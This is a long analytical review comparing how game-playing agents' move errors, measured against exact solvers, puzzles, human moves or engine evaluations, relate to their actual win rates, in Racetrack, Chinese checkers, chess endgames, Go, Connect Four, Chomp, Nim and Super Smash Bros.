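A rough calculation shows how much the two measures differ. Suppose a race lasts 15 turns and, on each turn, an agent independently has the same chance of choosing a fatal action as it did in the tests on random squares at rest. Passive imitation would then lose 9% of its races, reinforcement learning 18% and DAgger 60%. They actually lost 43%, 0% and 8%, respectively.

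### Shortest routes and thin margins

Gros and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the routes the agents take. A shortest path cuts corners and brakes as late as possible, so it runs close to positions from which the car can't be saved. An agent that copies such a path does well as long as it copies perfectly. Gros and colleagues suppose that agents trained with DAgger and reinforcement learning avoid states in which they might make a fatal decision, even when going through those states would be faster. They call this an "assumption". It is an inference from the crash rates and the longer routes, and nobody counted how often each agent entered a critical position.

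The braking example shows why the explanation is plausible. A car at speed four with six free squares ahead must brake four times in a row to stop. On a wet road, all four attempts succeed with probability 0.9^4, or about 66%, so the car crashes in 34% of cases even if its driver makes no error. If the driver starts braking one turn earlier, with ten free squares ahead, the chance of a crash falls to about 5%, because the car can still stop in time after at least one failed attempt. A wrong choice by the network is as harmful as a failed acceleration, so the wider margin also protects a driver that sometimes makes mistakes.

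The races from the start line fit this account. On a dry road, passive imitation won all of them, so it made no fatal errors. On a wet road it won fewer than half, while reinforcement learning's win rate hardly fell. Evidently, either the imitation agent's usual route left little room for a slip, or the agent coped badly with the unfamiliar positions that followed one. The win rates are consistent with either fault.

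The result of the action test has another possible explanation. The reinforcement learning agent may drive through many critical positions and handle them well because it has practised them, while its fatal choices lie in parts of the game it never visits. Such a test would favour passive imitation, since half of its data sets consist of random squares and velocities. The longer routes are some evidence that the agent avoids dangerous positions, but a long route can also pass close to walls.

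On a dry road, a solver could easily settle the question by checking which of the nine accelerations are fatal in each position an agent visits. These checks would give both the agent's exposure and its conditional error.

### Copying an expert who never slips

A more basic objection is that passive imitation taught the network the wrong behavior. The expert, A*, planned as if every acceleration would work and minimized only the number of turns. Its routes suit a driver who never slips or makes mistakes, but a network trained on 100,000 examples still makes mistakes, and any driver can slip on a wet road. The more closely the network copies those routes, the less margin it leaves for its own errors.

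As in the attacker-defender game, the labels treat all errors alike, whether they delay the car by one turn or make a crash unavoidable. The rewards do distinguish them. With 15 turns to go, the goal is worth 100 × 0.99^14, or about 86.9 points, and with 16 turns to go it is worth about 86.0. An extra turn therefore loses 0.9 points, whereas crashing instead of finishing loses about 137. Taking the extra turn raises the expected reward whenever it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

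Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the two objectives are not completely equivalent, but say that they serve the same purpose. This is true on a dry road, where the shortest safe route is best under both objectives. On a wet road, the rewards favour a slower and safer route, which an agent can't learn from A* labels.

In the thesis, Gros trained reinforcement learning agents on wet roads, where accelerations can fail, and on dry roads, then tested all of them on both. In wet races from the start line, the agent trained on exactly that task won 99.1%, the two trained only on dry roads won 81% and 82%, and passive imitation won 48%. If these separately trained agents are comparable, training on a wet road accounts for roughly a third of the gap between reinforcement learning and passive imitation.

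The rest of the gap is harder to explain by the rewards. Q-learning values a position by assuming that the agent will choose the best action on every later turn, so a perfectly trained agent on a dry road would take the shortest route, like A*. Yet the agents that Gros trained on dry roads were safer than those trained by passive imitation. One conjecture is that the crash penalty also lowered the network's estimates for similar positions near walls, which would make caution a by-product of imperfect learning.

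DAgger helps to separate the causes because it used the same A* labels as passive imitation. On dry roads with random starts, it closed about four-fifths of the gap between passive imitation and reinforcement learning. On wet roads, it closed between a third and a little over half. So training on the positions that the agent's own mistakes lead to seems to close most of the gap on dry roads. An expert that ignores slipping would explain much of the remaining gap on wet roads. But Gros and colleagues don't specify whether accelerations could fail while DAgger was collecting its data. If accelerations couldn't fail, DAgger also lacked practice in recovering from a slip.

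This makes avoidance a doubtful explanation for DAgger's results in particular. Every label it received pointed along a shortest route, so it was not trained to keep away from walls. It may instead have become better at recovering after leaving the route.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's caution depends on the rewards. Gros varied the crash penalty between 0 and −100 and trained six agents for each value. Successful races took fewer turns when the penalty was milder, and he infers from this speed that the policies were riskier, but the win rates did not change as consistently with the penalty. On the small map used for these tests, agents did best with penalties between −20 and −30. On a narrow ring-shaped track, −70 worked best for random starts, but training from the start line failed at that value. Agents with no penalty had trouble learning to avoid crashes.

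The most useful missing control is an agent trained to imitate a better expert. Racetrack has long been a benchmark for planners that account for chance, so a researcher could label positions with the acceleration most likely to lead to a finish on a wet road. If an agent trained by passive imitation of that expert crashed about as often as before, the choice of expert would not be the problem.

### Later work on where trained drivers fail

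Related work has focused on where agents fail. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* describes a method that simulates a trained network many times and maps its chance of safely reaching the goal from each region of the track. The map shows where the agent is more likely to fail, but not which decision made failure unavoidable.

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a "fault" as a choice that can take the agent from a state where some policy is certain to stay safe to a state where none is. It finds faults by working backward along a failed run. On a dry road, a fault is the same as a fatal error. On Racetrack's wet road, the definition would be too strict, because safety has to hold even if every later acceleration fails. Setting off in any direction that doesn't lead straight to the goal would then count as a fault. *Algorithms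 for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) also shows that the most effective of the earlier algorithms for checking whether a state is safe takes exponential time in the worst case.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find a safe route either. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a standard deep Q-learning agent on a different Racetrack map, and it reached the goal only half the time. It had always started from the start line and explored too little of the track. Their method, which restarts training from states where the agent performs far below the best result seen nearby, raised the success rate to 74%. The near-perfect record in the 2020 comparison was therefore partly due to the map.

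Gros, Groß and colleagues come closest to measuring exposure in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, which uses a version of Racetrack with traffic. They call a state critical if a crash will follow within a set number of turns unless some car changes its velocity, and they plot how often such states occur at each point on the map. Their definition depends on what happens if nobody reacts, whereas the one used so far depends on whether a fatal move is available. They studied only an agent trained by deep Q-learning, but the same count would work for an imitation agent driving the same roads.

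## Checking strong programs against exact solutions

In the Racetrack tests, the reinforcement learning agent won every dry race from rest but chose fatal actions in positions it probably never reached when driving. On the third view, those choices count against it, because an agent has mastered a game only if it is right in every position. A good match record may only mean that its opponents never found its mistakes. Several research groups have compared strong programs with exact solvers and found error rates from a few in a hundred thousand positions to about one in two. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each group counts as an error and which positions it samples.

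### Three grades for a Chinese checkers player

*Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games* (Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling, 2021) adapts the levels of solving a game into measures of an agent's play. The "ultra-weak" measure is how often an agent playing itself gets the result that perfect play would give. The "weak" measure is the share of games that end with that result when the opponent tries every possible reply. The "strong" measure is how often, across all positions in the game, the agent evaluates the position correctly and picks an optimal move.

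Researchers tested an AlphaZero-style agent on a small version of Chinese checkers, in which each player tries to move three pieces to the opposite corner of a four-by-four board. The game has 309,452 legal positions, and the first player can force a win. No position is a draw under perfect play, so an error in a won position always turns a win into a loss.

By the 12th round of training, the first player won every self-play game. By the 18th, the network correctly evaluated every position that came up in those games. Ahmad and colleagues then had the agent run 1,024 search simulations per move and followed every reply the opponent could make. The agent won 98.0% of these lines after 20 rounds of training and 97.6% after 40. An untrained network with the same search won 88.6%, so much of the agent's success on a board this small comes from search.

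A weak solution allows no losing lines. If an agent always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who finds one losing line can win with it every time.

Self-play may have stopped exposing the agent's remaining weaknesses. Once the agent had learned that the first player always wins, it had no reason to prefer one move over another as the second player. The average game shrank to about five turns, where the fastest possible win takes three. The agent chose moves almost perfectly in positions that its own play could lead to, but noticeably less well over all positions.

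### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in chess endgames

Chess endgames allow the same kind of test on a much stronger program. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. A move counted as an error only if it changed the guaranteed result, so slow wins counted the same as quick ones. The test covered all non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, but included only won and drawn positions in which the legal moves lead to different results. Every test position is therefore critical, and the error rate is the conditional error f from the earlier formula. Exposure does not affect this rate, because each position counts once, however rarely it occurs in real games.

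Haque and colleagues compared two networks from the same self-play training run, an early one with only 60 updates and the strongest one available in May 2021. They tested each as a raw policy and with 400 search simulations per move.

| Endgame | Positions | Early network, raw | Early network, search | Strong network, raw | Strong network, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
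| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

Across these six endgames, the early network's raw policy made a fatal error in 10% of positions and the strong network's in 0.23%. With search, the strong network erred about once in 29,000 positions and made no errors in the three-piece endgames.

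The paper also gives percentages for won and drawn positions separately, but some contradict the counts, which are the safer figures. For pawn against rook, the percentages show the strong network's error rate in won positions rising from 0.20% without search to 0.41% with 400 simulations, while the counts show errors falling from 13,227 to 196. For pawn against queen, the percentages imply at most about 130 raw policy errors, but the count is 6,132.

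Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by distance to checkmate, measured in moves. For drawn positions, they used the longest path to checkmate after a losing move. The raw policy made more errors at distances that few positions share. The network may have rarely seen such positions in training, but they left counting the training positions to future work. Positions at unusual distances might also be harder. Search corrected every error at short distances but left some at longer ones.

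Search occasionally replaced the raw policy's correct move with a wrong one. In one position, advancing a pawn to d4 wins and moving the king to b3 only draws. The raw policy gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% against 34.8%. However, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the king move, which led the program to choose that move even with 1,600 simulations, the largest budget in the main tests. At about 2,200 simulations the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 onward the program played the pawn move.

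A program could get a perfect score on this test and still fail to win a won endgame. Like Garrido Merchán's queen network, it could keep the win on every move without ever delivering checkmate. Haque and colleagues leave open how often Leela would run into the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared Leela with Stockfish, a leading engine of a different design, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023). They used the same definition of an error and tested selected endgames with three and four pieces, plus a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endgames. They left out lost positions but kept ones where no move could be an error, such as king and bishop against a lone king, where checkmate is impossible.

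Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Stockfish did better in the three-piece endgames and most of the five-piece ones, and Leela in most of the four-piece ones. When the engines searched up to 400 nodes on a few four-piece sets, both made far fewer errors and the gap between them narrowed. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850, the highest setting Stockfish offered, so an unrestricted Stockfish may play better than these figures suggest.

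When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish gave up a win in 2,388 of 931,942 sampled positions. The pawn was under attack in 87% of these errors, compared with 57.5% of the positions that Stockfish played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues note that human players rarely miss the chance to take such a pawn.

The two studies also give very different figures for Leela. In queen against rook, its raw policy erred in 0.99% of positions in the later study and 0.25% in the earlier one, even though the earlier test contained only critical positions. The later study used a newer version of the program and the rating setting, and the paper doesn't identify the network. An error rate therefore applies to a particular network and configuration, not to Leela in general.

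### KataGo in Go endgames

No solver can handle a full-sized game of Go, but some endgame puzzles split into small independent fights that a solver can analyse separately before combining the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used 22 such puzzles to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. White moves first in each puzzle and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly, so White loses the game if it gives up a single point.

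A move counted as correct if it led to the best final score. White's errors in these puzzles are fatal, but by this standard a player who is already losing can make an error that only increases the losing margin. KataGo got one position in the test wrong at every search budget. Black was to move in that position and was already losing, so the error did not change who won.

On the original puzzles, KataGo's strong network found a correct move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with 100 search visits. Husna and Müller also had the solver play out adapted versions of some puzzles perfectly and tested KataGo on the resulting 126 positions. These positions were easier, since many had several winning moves and the later ones had fewer points left to contest. KataGo scored 94.3% on them without search and 98.3% with search.

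KataGo then played the solver from these easier positions, using 500 visits per move, and kept the win in 90.8% of the games. That is lower than its accuracy on single moves because one error is enough to lose. If KataGo chose correctly 98.3% of the time, it would play a short endgame of five or six moves without an error about 91% of the time. This calculation is rough because the two tests used different search budgets.

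More search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the budget from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits and then switched to a losing one. In another, White had a forced win, but KataGo failed to find the only winning move after more than 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% after every move.

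The measured error rate here also depends on which move is used as the reference. Husna and Müller also checked whether KataGo chose the move with the best "incentive", a measure from combinatorial game theory of how much a move improves the position. In one set of 345 positions, the strong raw policy always chose a move that led to the best score, but it chose the move with the best incentive only 72.8% of the time.

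Highly regarded programs can fall well short of perfect play. Husna and Müller cite earlier work on awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. When researchers solved the game, they found that its two top programs, which experts had assumed were almost perfect, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues applied the third view to complete games from the opening position. Their AlphaZero agent played 60 games of Connect Four against itself, 20 for each of three training runs, and matched the solver on 78.5% of 2,165 moves. Every game contained at least one error. Slower wins count as errors because the solver gives faster wins a higher score, so the 78.5% figure does not separate fatal errors from harmless ones.

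Counting the first disc as move 0, the first error came at move 0.867 on average, so at least eight of the 60 games began with an error on the opening disc. These opening errors must all be fatal. With best play, the first player wins only with its last disc, which earns the lowest winning score, so any opening move with a worse score gives up the win.

The same reasoning applies as long as both sides have matched the solver. The first error gives up the win if the first player makes it, but only leads to a faster loss if the second player does. Kong and colleagues could therefore have used their data to count how many of the 60 games had a fatal first error.

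The other game was Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned top-left square loses. The solver labels moves only in won positions, where a correct move must leave the opponent in a lost position. Every error in the Chomp figures is therefore fatal.

Kong and colleagues also trained a version of the agent with an extra objective that rewarded its network for matching the solver's moves. They tested both versions on whole games and on a small sample of positions reached by random play.

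| Game | Training | Correct moves in whole games | Games without an error | Correct moves in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| | Self-play and solver labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| | Self-play and solver labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
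| | Self-play and solver labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

On both rectangular Chomp boards, the agent trained only by self-play made a fatal error on the first move of every game. It made no errors in the printed games on square boards, where it followed a simple winning strategy that doesn't work on rectangular boards. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving two arms of equal length, and then mirrors the opponent's moves.

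The paper presents these results as a gap between strong play and perfect play, but it reports no matches against people or other programs, so it doesn't establish how strong the agents were. The agents also trained on only 14,000 self-play games for Connect Four and 7,000 for each Chomp board. In chess, Leela's raw error rate fell more than fortyfold between the early and the strong network, so some of the errors in Connect Four and Chomp may be due more to short training than to a limit of the method.

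Kong and colleagues also counted positions that were lost under perfect play but that the player to move went on to win. In Connect Four, these made up 117 of 814 lost positions, or 14.4%. In each case, the opponent must have made a fatal error later in the game. Because AlphaZero learns its value estimates from final results, it learns to treat these lost positions as wins.

The count doesn't measure error, however, because a single late mistake affects many earlier positions. On the 9 × 10 Chomp board, the agent trained with solver labels made far fewer errors than the one trained only by self-play, yet 14.0% of its lost positions later turned into wins, compared with 3.1% for the self-play agent. The first player made an error in 26 of the solver-trained agent's 60 games, at about the 12th move on average. By then the second player had faced about six lost positions per game, or about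 155 in total. If the first player didn't recover, nearly all of these would have turned into wins, which is close to the reported count of 149. The agent trained only by self-play made its first error on the opening move, so fewer lost positions came before a mistake.

### Nim

In an impartial game such as Chomp, both players have the same moves in any position. The best-known example is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The nim-sum is the result of writing the heap sizes in binary and adding the columns without carrying. A position is lost for the player to move if its nim-sum is zero, and won otherwise.

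In binary, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The ones column contains five 1s, the twos and fours columns contain two each, and the eights column contains one. The nim-sum has a 1 in each column with an odd number of 1s, so it is 1001, or 9. The only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, which brings the nim-sum to zero.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style agent on this position and on versions that add a sixth heap of 11 and then a seventh of 13. They compared the network's top move with the winning moves given by the nim-sum and checked whether its value estimate had the right sign. They tested all 3,840 five-heap positions and random samples of 10,000 for six and seven heaps. A revised version of the paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026 (Queen Mary University of London, *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou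 show AI's game-playing still has flaws*, 2026).

The value estimate had the right sign in 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. With seven heaps, the network's choice of moves was also close to random. The agent's Elo rating still rose during training on all three versions of the game, but with seven heaps it largely stopped rising after about 420 rounds. Zhou and Riis calculated the rating from games against earlier copies of the agent, so the rise shows only that the agent was beating weaker copies of itself.

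Even where the network did well overall, it could fail badly on a single position. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine. The policy gave taking eight, which loses, a probability of 97.4%. The value network correctly rated that move as terrible, but after more than four million simulations the search had tried the winning move only about nine times and still hadn't settled on it. More search helps only if the policy gives the right move enough probability for the search to explore it.

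The search also failed on the opening position with seven heaps. The paper lists three winning moves, but one of them, taking seven from the heap of nine, must be a mistake, because the nim-sum shows that the winning move in that heap is to take three. The other two moves are correct, and the search had found neither after four million simulations.

Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty to parity (whether a number is odd or even). Seeing most of the board in chess or Go usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but in Nim one hidden heap can make it impossible to tell. They supported this explanation with two control experiments on five heaps. When they replaced the networks with lookup tables, the agent chose the right move about twice as often. When they changed the rules so that each player could take only from certain heaps, which removes the need for parity, the network learned the best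 strategy within ten rounds of training. They don't claim that AlphaZero-style methods can never master Nim, and they didn't test every network or setting.

Showing the network more than the current position may help in Nim. In *NIM*, Queen Mary University of London's demonstration of Riis's work, a network that sees only the current position stays near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn how to respond to the change. Kong and colleagues similarly gave a Chomp network the last three positions, but it didn't help, and accuracy in whole games was only 48.3% on the smaller rectangular board and 46.3% on the larger one. They suggest that a move in Chomp changes too much of the board for a short history to reveal a simple rule.

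### Positions that never arise in play

An agent may never face many of the positions in these tests, such as four chess pieces placed at random. Zhou and Riis distinguish between a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an "expert", which finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion can lack knowledge of most of the game if its own moves keep it away from the positions it doesn't understand.

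One example is a game of Nim that has one heap of two counters and many heaps of one. With 100 single counters, the first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Each player can then take only one counter at a time, so the first player is certain to take the last. An agent that has memorized this one move always wins when it moves first. It would need to know whether the number of single counters is odd or even only if the larger heap were still there later in the game, and its first move prevents that.

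In the small Chinese checkers game, after 20 rounds of training, the agent's own moves combined with every possible opponent reply led to only 22,633 positions, about 7% of the legal total. Errors in the other 93% could not make it lose a game from the usual starting position. But the agent still lost 2% of the lines within the smaller set, so some of its mistakes were in positions it could reach.

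To excuse an error on these grounds, a researcher has to show that no opponent can bring the agent to the position, and watching the agent play itself isn't enough. On the larger rectangular Chomp board, the agent trained with solver labels played 60 games without an error but chose a losing move in six of the 35 sampled positions. Those six positions might be unreachable when the agent plays first, or another opponent might reach them with moves the agent would never choose for the other side. Unlike Ahmad and colleagues, Kong and colleagues didn't follow every possible reply.

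The reply also fails if the agent's own errors lead it into unfamiliar positions. In Connect Four, the agent sometimes gave up a forced win with its first disc, on the empty board that starts every game. Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves in a real game against Stockfish. Zhou and Riis gave the position to a later version of Leela's network, which didn't find the checkmate after searching more than a million positions.

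An opponent may also look for weaknesses on purpose. Husna and Müller describe work by Wang and colleagues, who trained programs to exploit KataGo. These programs won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 97% when it used some search. They often reached positions that almost never came up against ordinary opponents.

Husna and Müller point out that amateur and professional Go players use KataGo to study positions from games it never played. KataGo's ability to avoid a position in its own games does not help a player who asks it for the best move in that position.

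## Move accuracy and playing strength where no exact solution exists

Exact solvers don't cover ordinary middlegame positions in chess or Go, so a researcher who wants to count errors there has to choose a substitute for perfect play. On the fourth view, such counts matter little because an agent's purpose is to win games. Whole-game results are therefore the measure of its strength, and move accuracy can at most help explain them. A match also needs no reference move, because the rules decide who won.

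Without a solver, researchers can measure how often an agent chooses the move that a strong human made in a recorded game. They can also measure its accuracy on puzzles, which are positions with a known solution. A third method is to have a strong engine evaluate the position before and after each move and count any drop as the move's error. All three require fewer resources than long matches, but each can rank two agents in the wrong order.

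### Agreement with human players

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go entirely from self-play and won 100–0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a world champion. DeepMind also trained a network to predict human moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network but produced a weaker engine, as described in the *Neural Networks for Chess* example cited earlier. The self-taught engine was more than 500 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an average score of about 0.95 per game.

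The better predictor of human moves didn't necessarily make fewer errors. If the human blundered, an agent can match the record only by repeating the blunder. Many positions also have several moves that keep the guaranteed result, and the game record contains only one of them. If a position has four winning moves and experts choose each equally often, an agent that always plays one of the four never makes a fatal error there but agrees with the record only a quarter of the time.

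It also matters which humans the agent is compared with. In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to play Super Smash Bros. Melee, a video game in which two characters fight in real time. Both players act at once, 60 times a second, so the definition of a guaranteed result for turn-taking games doesn't directly apply. The networks, one with about 10 million weights and the other with about 75 million, learned to predict the players' controller inputs in about 840,000 replays of ranked human matches.

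Janati and colleagues measured agreement by prediction loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the player's actual input. A lower loss means closer agreement. After this first stage, called pretraining, they continued supervised training on increasingly narrow selections of replays, the last consisting mostly of games won by players of the high rank Master. They then also trained the smaller network to match the larger one's output probabilities. All four networks played the same schedule of 152 games against other programs.

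| Network | Overall prediction loss | Loss weighted to strong winners | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M, pretrained | 0.797 | 0.812 | 32.2% |
| 75M, pretrained | 0.765 | 0.775 | 45.4% |
| 10M, after further training | 0.769 | 0.757 | 69.7% |
| 75M, after further training | 0.741 | 0.725 | 80.9% |

The 10M network with further training won 37 more games than the pretrained 75M network, although its overall loss was slightly worse, equivalent to giving the human's input a typical probability of 46.3% instead of 46.5%. The difference in games won is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

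The two networks differ in training as well as size, so the result doesn't show that small networks play better than large ones. Once the 75M network had also received further training, it won more games than the 10M network. All four networks in the table learned by imitation, so a gap between accuracy and strength can appear without reinforcement learning. The overall loss includes the inputs of losing and lower-ranked players, and there is little reason to train a strong agent to copy them. In the last stage of narrowing the replays, the networks got better at predicting the inputs of Master-rank winners while their overall loss rose.

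The weighted loss gives 90% of its weight to winners of Master rank and 10% to winners of Diamond rank, and it ranks all four networks in the order of their results. The overall loss already orders five of the six pairs of networks correctly, so the weighted loss improves on it for only one pair. Janati and colleagues had also used the weighted loss to choose which version of each network to keep after further training. A fairer test would use networks that were not selected with it.

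### Solving puzzles and winning games

A typical chess puzzle has only one winning move, so a wrong answer is a fatal error if the published solution is right. Puzzle accuracy therefore comes closer to measuring the conditional error than agreement with humans does. But puzzle-makers choose positions that contain a win to find, so puzzle accuracy covers only one kind of critical position.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026, *Beyond Search-Imitation*) compared puzzle accuracy with results for chess networks that play without search. They started with a strong network, released by the Leela Chess Zero project, that had learned to imitate the moves a search prefers. They trained eight versions of it by self-play reinforcement learning, each for 2,000 steps, or about two million positions.

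The versions differed in whether and how training encouraged the agent to try a variety of moves. Two had no such encouragement, and two had an "entropy bonus", which favours spreading probability over all legal moves. The other four had a penalty for departing from the original network's preferences. Two of these used the "reverse" form of the penalty, which lets the network concentrate on a few of the original's favoured moves, and two used the "forward" form, which pushes it to keep some probability on all of them. In each pair, one version chose its self-play moves with a fixed degree of randomness, and the other became less random as the result grew clearer.

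Each version attempted 100,000 puzzles from Lichess, an online chess site, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. The ratings come from a tournament in which each pair of networks played 200 games and each version played another 1,000 against the original.

| Training | Randomness in self-play | Puzzles solved | Rating change (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 93.85% | 0 |
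| No pressure for variety | Adaptive | 94.06% | +9.8 |
| | Fixed | 94.04% | −0.5 |
| Entropy bonus | Adaptive | 94.90% | −5.8 |
| | Fixed | 94.00% | +6.6 |
| Reverse penalty | Adaptive | 94.83% | +16.2 |
| | Fixed | 94.78% | +9.6 |
| Forward penalty | Adaptive | 94.87% | +11.7 |
| | Fixed | 94.72% | +16.6 |
| Supervised training on puzzles | – | 96.80% | −258.0 |

All eight versions trained by reinforcement learning solved more puzzles than the original, with gains of 0.15 to 1.05 percentage points. Their rating changes ranged from −5.8 to +16.6 points. The version with the largest gain on puzzles had the lowest rating of the eight.

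Miłosz and colleagues conclude that the two measures vary independently, but these eight versions are weak evidence for that. Each rating has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which accounts only for chance in the game results. They trained each version once, so the variation in rating between training runs is unknown. The correlation between puzzle accuracy and rating is about 0.2 across the eight versions in the table, but it rises to about 0.7 without the adaptive entropy version, so the apparent independence depends heavily on a single training run. Miłosz and colleagues also chose the strength of each bonus or penalty based on puzzle accuracy, and other settings might have produced stronger players.

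The last row of the table shows a control in which the original network was trained for the same 2,000 steps by supervised learning on puzzle solutions, with every test puzzle removed from the training data. It failed 3.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 6.15% for the original, and its accuracy on a separate set of 20,000 hard puzzles rose from 60% to 68%. Yet in 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. This result comes from a single training run, but the drop of about 260 points is far larger than any difference among the other versions, which makes it much harder to explain away.

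Miłosz and colleagues blame the mismatch between the puzzle positions and those that the network reaches in its own games. The damage may have been worse because every puzzle contains a winning move, whereas most positions in a game do not. A network trained only on puzzles might learn to play as if every position had a winning move, and give up material for attacks that don't work. Checking whether the control's 730 losses usually began with an unsound attack could test this conjecture.

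The control gives reason for caution about the view that fatal errors explain the gap in results. It nearly halved its failures on one large set of critical positions but became a far weaker player. A lower conditional error predicts better results only if the test positions resemble the critical positions the agent will face in play, including those where it must defend or just avoid a damaging move.

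A very weak player can also score fairly well on puzzles. One network with a much stronger entropy bonus and fixed randomness solved 83% of a smaller set of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 93.5% for the original, but lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original.

### Slack moves and the engine's evaluation

A strong engine can grade every move of a game, including moves in positions that no puzzle-maker would choose. In Go, the engine estimates the final margin in points. If a player was on course to win by 20 points before a move and by 12 after it, the move lost 8 points. But losing those points may be reasonable for an agent trained to win rather than to maximize its margin.

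Suppose an agent is ahead by 20 points and can choose between two moves. One keeps the full lead but allows a complicated fight, and the agent estimates its chance of winning at 95%. The other gives up 8 points to settle the fight and raises the estimate to 98%. An agent that maximizes only its chance of winning takes the safer move, which Go players call a slack move. If both moves keep the win under perfect play, the slack move is a harmless error at worst. It may be the better choice if either the agent or its opponent can make mistakes.

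*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) traces slack moves to the reward. Programs modelled on AlphaGo receive 1 for any win and 0 for any loss, so the reward doesn't favour a win by 30 points over a win by half a point. Pasqualini and colleagues instead trained a program to maximize its final score on a nine-by-nine board. After 1.4 million self-play games, it had stopped improving and was weaker than SAI, a similar program trained to win. The score-trained program won 48% of its games against a version of SAI rated 3000 and 15.5% against one rated 3500.

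The score-trained program also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, despite a clear advantage in several of them. In balanced positions, it sometimes tried to increase its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost the game as a result. An engine that evaluates moves by points would also favor a larger margin, though it might not have rated these moves well. This was only one training run, and it doesn't show that score is useless as a training signal. KataGo, for example, uses score as a secondary goal alongside winning.

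Slack moves can badly distort a comparison between humans and programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used KataGo to grade 200 recent professional games and 200 games from open computer tournaments. It counted a move as an error if KataGo estimated that the move lost more than three points. The programs made errors on 21.0% of their moves and the professionals on 5.0%. Late in the game, the programs' error rate rose above 25–30%.

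Cerioli and colleagues offer two explanations for the errors. Programs that are far ahead make slack moves, and programs that are far behind often play on, making hopeless invasions that lose still more points. Human professionals usually resign such games. The computer games ended with an average margin of 109 points, compared with 19 in the professionals' games. Cerioli and colleagues don't report how many of the errors came from each cause.

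To remove both effects, Cerioli and colleagues kept only the contested part of each game, discarding everything after KataGo's estimate of a player's winning chance first went outside the range from 10% to 90%. The programs' error rate fell from 21.0% to 2.1%, while the professionals' rate fell only from 5.0% to 4.4%. The programs therefore went from about four times the professionals' error rate to about half of it.

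The filtered figures are a better guide to errors that matter, but the averages for professionals and programs cover different mixes of opening and later moves. All the professional games were still contested at move 35, and many stayed that way much longer, while the number of contested computer games dropped sharply after the opening. The professionals' error rate was almost zero in their first 40 moves, about 5–10% in the middle of the game and close to 15% near the end. The programs' average therefore gives more weight to the opening, where the professionals also made few errors. In Cerioli and colleagues' move-by-move plot, the programs' error rate stays low throughout, but the later part of the curve is based on the few computer games that were still close.

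Those few games are also a selective sample. A large mistake tends to push a game out of the contested range, so the remaining games are mostly those in which nobody has made one or the players' mistakes have cancelled out. If the code also discards the move that takes a game out of the range, the filter removes the errors that decide games.

Filtering for contested positions can miss critical ones. A player with a 95% chance of winning may have only one move that keeps the win, and the filter leaves that position out. It can also keep positions where the chances are even but every reasonable move is equally good.

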